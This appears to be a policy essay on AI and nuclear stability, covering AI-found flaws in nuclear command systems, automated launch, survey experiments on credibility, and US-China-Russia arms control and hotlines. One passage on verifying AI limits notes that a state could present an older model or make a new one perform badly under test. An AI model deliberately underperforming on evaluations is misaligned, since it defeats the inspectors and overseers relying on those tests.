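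In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model could discover and exploit previously unknown software flaws, as Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*. Reviewers could use such models to find flaws in nuclear systems before an enemy does.

A government reviewing its own network has an advantage because it can let an AI model study the designs in isolation, while an attacker would know much less about such a secret system. Repairing the network would be harder than reviewing it, since no government can switch off its early-warning network while it builds a better one.

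### Using AI inside nuclear command systems

Lalwani and Winter-Levy's guidance is about protecting nuclear command systems from an enemy's AI. They say little about whether a state should use AI in its own command systems, the question most other specialists focus on.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that putting AI into the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. Scharre and Depp (2026) returned to the question in June in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* and found that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The Pentagon is adopting AI mainly for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, but has also made progress in using it to defend nuclear command networks against cyberattack.

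Intelligence analysis also informs nuclear decisions, as Isabelle Williams points out in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, which the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative published in September 2026. A president may keep sole authority to launch while relying on AI-generated assessments of what the enemy is doing, perhaps with too little time to question them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that automation bias makes such questioning less likely. Requiring a human to make the final decision does not solve this problem.

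Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and regular check that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. She argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Her reviews would be broader than the one Lalwani and Winter-Levy propose, because they would cover failures that happen without an enemy as well as what an enemy could break.

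How much could go wrong depends on what the AI does. In another paper for the Washington roundtable, Austin Long, a former senior nuclear official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, goes through the five functions of nuclear command and control.

| Function | Possible use of AI | Long's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Combine radar, infrared and intelligence data to judge whether an attack has begun | Probably a modest risk of false alarms compared with today's partly automated systems |
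| Decision-making | Find information for a president or recommend options | Grows as AI moves from looking things up to giving advice, and is extreme if AI decides alone |
| Planning | Sort satellite images and plan bomber routes | Fairly low, though a flood of new options could strain decision-makers |
| Force management | Predict repairs and keep software up to date | Modest or negligible |
| Force direction | Reroute launch orders around damaged links or reassign weapons to new targets | Low for rerouting orders, high for redesigning an attack as it happens |

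Early warning is the most disputed case. Long is fairly relaxed about it because the United States can compare a new signal with years of data on missile launches. Roundtable participants worried that using AI to combine warning data could make accidents more likely. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that very little data exists on nuclear crises, so a system trained on other crises could misread one. These views are fairly easy to reconcile because recognising a missile is a different task from judging whether a government is about to fire one. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and it contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

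AI's role could also expand gradually from safe tasks to dangerous ones. Putting the Black Book, the American president's binder of nuclear options, on a tablet would change little. The tablet could then link to databases, suggest information the president hasn't asked for, and eventually recommend an option. Long thinks each step is potentially reasonable but probably riskier than the last. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes that a tool approved for a supporting task should need new tests and new approval before it is used closer to a launch decision. Officials could decide where to start using the criteria in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), under which uses are lower risk if failure has small consequences, a person has time to check the result, and the tool is easy to isolate when something goes wrong.

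### Why a leader might automate launch anyway

A government may learn from a review that automatic launch is dangerous, but some leaders might want it for that reason. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. That wouldn't stop a computer unless someone had programmed it to take the consequences into account, so a leader could make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a machine, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

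Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in Britain. All participants read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does so. In the human-controlled version, Putin only issues the order to his military. In the automated version, Russia's AI would launch as soon as its sensors detected NATO's action, and Western intelligence agencies have confirmed that the system is switched on.

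The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each version. Those who read about automation put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and 20% of them strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 11% of the other group. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The automated threat still seemed more credible, but the difference in people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

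In October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament read both versions in random order. They found the automated threat no more believable, putting the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the machine, or may have thought that automation would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

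Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call these effects "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. Making the threat explicit had a large effect even without automation. In the first experiment, 35% of people thought nuclear use likely after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. The researchers also told respondents that the automated system was real. An actual leader might be bluffing, and would have to convince opponents that the system was real without showing them the code.

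AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to machines, partly because AI is vulnerable to deception and has little relevant data to learn from. Even the Soviet Perimeter system passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Most leaders would probably refuse to automate more than that, but Long notes that automation could appeal to a ruler who trusts neither his generals nor a successor.

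A general call to review nuclear systems offers little protection against such a ruler. He may find the risk of an accident useful because it frightens his opponent, and a review that made the system more reliable could make his threat more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that governments announce that they would punish the development of automated launch, for example with sanctions. They also recommend stronger second-strike forces, so that fewer states feel they need automation to guarantee retaliation. Stronger forces should help with a state that fears a first strike, but much less with one that wants to seize territory.

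### What reviews can do when nuclear systems change slowly

A review may find problems much faster than a government can fix them. New submarines and warhead upgrades take around a decade, while AI can advance noticeably within months. Generous and his colleagues doubt that changes to existing systems can guard against every weakness AI might find. They want the United States to develop a wide range of other ways to retaliate, though they admit this could start an arms race.

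However, many repairs can be made without building a new submarine. A government can correct software, disconnect a system that doesn't need to be online, or use different suppliers for two backup networks. It can change procedures even faster, such as by requiring officers to confirm a warning with different kinds of sensors before treating it as real. A review can also lead engineers to change equipment they are still designing, when changes are cheapest.

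Governments would have to repeat these reviews whenever AI models improved substantially. Contact with frontier companies would be especially valuable because when a company holds back a powerful model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, government experts could use it to check their own networks before rivals have anything similar.

The worst result of a review would be finding a serious flaw that takes years to repair. Leaders who learned of one might become more afraid of a surprise attack and delegate launch authority to compensate, a dangerous reaction that Lalwani and Winter-Levy warn about. Reviewers who report a flaw should therefore also propose a temporary safeguard, such as a separate backup link that keeps launch decisions with national leaders.

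## Arms control and crisis communication with China and Russia

Lalwani and Winter-Levy also want nuclear rivals to keep talking. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that governments should "double down on arms control dialogues" and strengthen the ethical, political and legal constraints on using nuclear weapons. The Foreign Affairs essay applies these constraints to a splendid first strike and other escalatory steps. Lalwani also wants governments to keep channels of communication open so that an accident doesn't grow into a war. She counts both arms control and open channels as no-regrets moves.

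Lalwani and Winter-Levy propose no treaty text, no way to verify an agreement and no sequence of talks. Their advice rests on the idea that the constraints that helped restrain American leaders during the US nuclear monopoly might also hold back a leader who believed AI had made a first strike possible.

### Arms control in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, although inspections had stopped in 2020. According to a November 2026 paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up were key obstacles to extending the treaty. In May 2026, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation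 Treaty, held every five years, ended without consensus, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

All three powers are expanding or modernising their forces. China has more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China tested a missile over the Pacific in July, and the United States is working on Golden Dome, a planned missile shield. Perry World House doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers. It considers AI one of the more promising places to restart arms control, because governments' worries about military AI have already produced modest progress.

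### What the governments discussed in 2026

The United States and China held official talks on AI, military crisis communication and nuclear weapons in 2026, mostly in separate meetings. The first AI dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of the dialogue in November.

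China and the United States described the September agreement differently. China's statement said that AI "must be kept under human control", while the American one announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the incident channel. Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the agreement has no verification or enforcement. She treats it as a set of confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control.

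Military officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for annual talks on crisis communication. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen. Associated Press called the resulting agreements modest. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, said the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks. A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

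Russia had no regular arms control talks with the United States before Shenzhen. In June, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said Washington had signalled some interest in discussing strategic stability but would have to change its position on Russia before full talks could happen, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. In October he still saw no basis for such talks, the Russian news site Vesti reported (Mironov, 2026). The two sides met only occasionally, at events such as sessions of the UN General Assembly. Putin spoke more warmly of the Shenzhen format, calling it "useful and substantive", but this did not commit him to anything.

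Lalwani and Winter-Levy's advice about mixed teams of experts also applies here, because Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who discussed the incident channel before Xi's visit, are economic officials. They can agree to report AI incidents, but they would need nuclear specialists to tell them which ones would alarm the people running an early-warning system.

### Four kinds of agreement

Governments could carry out the advice in several ways. These address different fears, and a rival could verify some of them much better than others.

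| Measure | Fear it addresses | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge of human control over nuclear launch | A machine starts a nuclear war | Very little, since the evidence is inside secret launch systems |
| Promise not to interfere with nuclear command systems | A cyberattack prevents retaliation | Only the breaches it happens to discover |
| Hotlines and notifications | An accident looks like an attack | Whether the other side answers and gives notice |
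| Limits on AI that threatens survivable forces | Submarines and missile trucks become easy to find | Interceptors and large sensor networks, but not software |

### Human control over launch

The pledge of human control has the most official support. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement Bessent described is broader, because it covers all major military operations, but also vaguer, since a human could be "involved" by planning an attack or by merely approving a computer's recommendation. Russia is not a party to either.

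Perry World House writes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow algorithms that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but haven't yet formally committed to renouncing them. Kimball calls for such a commitment, ideally a binding one, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the United States, Russia and China have not agreed on what "meaningful human control" means in practice. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants Washington and Beijing to define the phrase together, so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of automation.

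Even a strict definition would not cover most of the reactions that worry Lalwani and Winter-Levy. A state could keep the pledge and still delegate launch authority to a missile crew, because the crew is human. It could also adopt launch on warning, as long as a person approved the launch in the few minutes available. Some of Kimball's other proposals address these reactions more directly. He wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. He also suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI systems from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation.

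Nobody could easily check whether a state was keeping its pledge, because the relevant software is among its best-guarded secrets. This may not matter much for most governments, since their leaders want to make the launch decision themselves. A leader who automated launch to frighten an opponent would have to tell the opponent, so that violation would become public. The harder case is a state that secretly automates retaliation because it fears a first strike.

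### Command networks

Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposed rules in September on AI-enabled attacks against nuclear command systems. Both belong to an unofficial US-China dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. They reasoned, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack. Sisson therefore proposed that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems, and Jiang proposed a red line against AI attacking those systems autonomously.

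These rules leave a large gap because they don't cover attacks that a person orders. The cyberattack that Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider the most plausible threat to retaliation is one a government would launch deliberately, perhaps using AI for the technical work. A full promise not to interfere would cover such an attack, but a rival could never verify compliance. Malware is useful only while it stays hidden, so an inspection that found none would prove little. A government that found an intruder would also have trouble telling sabotage from espionage, because both begin with getting into the network.

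Neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly endorsed the proposals when they appeared. China shares some of the concern. Its ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation. Russia does not take part in the dialogue.

### Hotlines and notifications

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

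Beijing has accepted more on crisis communication than on any other measure that goes beyond a general statement. It has accepted the AI incident channel, and in September the US and Chinese militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Washington and Moscow can build on much older arrangements. They set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range missiles.

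But a hotline helps only if the other side answers quickly, because leaders judging a possible nuclear attack have only minutes. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take calls from American officials. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that no Chinese official wants to speak to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

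A calculation with invented numbers shows why slow answers are dangerous. Suppose the United States finds malware in its command network and thinks there is a 20% chance that China put it there deliberately. Suppose also that an innocent Chinese government would call promptly 90% of the time, and a guilty one 60% of the time, in order to buy time. If the call comes, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

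$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.14$$

or about 14%. If no call comes, it rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

or 50%. The call reassures Washington only a little, because a guilty government can lie. Silence is far more alarming, and an innocent government that needed days to agree on an answer would also be silent. American officials who knew about the delay would read less into the silence, but then the hotline would be doing very little.

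Governments could reduce this problem by deciding in advance who may send a short holding message without waiting for the leadership. They could also practise, since a state can test a hotline every week without alarming anyone.

### Why software is hard to verify

Limits on AI that threatens survivable nuclear forces would address the fear behind most of the other limits, but they would be the hardest to enforce. Cold War treaties mostly limited things that satellites and inspectors could count. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, capped each side's missile defence sites and interceptors until the United States withdrew in 2002. A new agreement could limit orbiting interceptors or large underwater sensor networks in much the same way.

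Limits on software that finds missile trucks would be hard to verify because an inspector would have almost nothing to count. Suppose an old model finds 20 of a rival's 100 trucks in a set of satellite images, and a new one finds 60 in the same set. The inspector would still see the same satellites, computers and building. An inspector could ask to test the model, but the state that owns it could present an older version or make the new one perform badly. A realistic test would also require the rival to provide pictures of its hidden trucks, which would give the owner the training data it wants. The owner wouldn't let the rival study the real system either, because the rival would learn how to hide from it.

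One proposed answer is to build a tamper-resistant component into AI chips that could record how a chip was used, or refuse to run a job that broke an agreed rule, so that a rival could check compliance without seeing the model. This might work for a limit on very large training runs, which need thousands of advanced chips. It is much less suitable for truck-hunting software, which could probably run on far fewer machines and whose calculations look much like those of a program that counts tractors.

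The idea is also far from ready to support a treaty. Chips already in data centres would have to be replaced or fitted with the component. Each government would suspect the other of building a back door into it, and a state holding the chips would have years to try to defeat the protection. The agreements that Washington and Beijing reached in September do not use anything like it.

Perry World House is more optimistic about agreements on military AI in general. It argues that the speed of AI progress matters less than how fast armed forces absorb it, so an agreement reached now would not be out of date within months. It also argues that private companies' testing standards are already partly public, so an agreement can refer to them more easily than to a classified programme. This is a good argument for common rules on testing the AI in a state's own command systems, but a weak one for limiting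 intelligence software, which a state has every reason to keep secret.

Political agreement looks distant as well. China has little reason to accept limits on warheads while its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It might be more interested in limiting American tools for finding its missiles, but it argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Russia would presumably want limits on American missile defence, which the Trump administration is expanding. Averre (2026) observes in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* that the three governments must first agree on what to negotiate.

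### Would the country leading in AI sign?

Pimpale claims that a large AI lead could make the risks of a first strike acceptable. One objection to arms control is therefore that a country expecting such a lead would have no reason to sign a treaty that protected only the country behind in AI. If the United States gave up software for finding missile trucks, for example, China's deterrent would be safer and Washington would seem to get nothing in return.

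The leading side would get a lower risk of accidental war, because the weaker side's frightened reactions endanger both. As an illustration, suppose a rival that feels secure has a 0.1% chance each year of launching by mistake, and delegating launch authority raises this to 0.5%. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would rise from about 2% to about 9.5%. Good missile defences might stop a single stray missile, but a commander who wrongly believed a war had begun might fire many more.

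Whether this is enough depends on what the leading country has to give up. A hotline doesn't weaken its position in the AI competition, so even a small reduction in risk makes one worth having. But a government confident of a decisive lead might well refuse to give up a real military advantage. The record so far fits this pattern. Lonergan notes that the dialogue and incident channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and Bessent said that the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition.

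The leading country might accept more limits if it wasn't sure of staying ahead. By Pimpale's own estimate, the US lead is only months, so Washington can't assume it will last. The United States would lose a great deal if a rival's AI learned to find American submarines.

### Reassurance and damage limitation

The American policy of damage limitation creates a more awkward problem, because American war plans target China's missiles. An American diplomat who told Beijing that those missiles were safe would be contradicting plans that Chinese officials know about.

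Winter-Levy explained that some supporters of damage limitation value it because it makes American threats to escalate more credible. For that to work, the rival has to believe that the United States could destroy many of its weapons. Lalwani and Winter-Levy want to weaken that belief, so a serious effort to reassure China and Russia would also mean giving up part of what these supporters want from damage limitation.

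The United States can avoid the contradiction by making narrower promises. It can promise to keep humans in charge of launch, forbid AI to attack command networks on its own, and report accidents, all without changing any of its targets. These promises should reduce the danger of an unintended war. They would do much less to reassure a Chinese planner who fears a deliberate American strike, and who could reasonably point out that Washington has not ruled one out.
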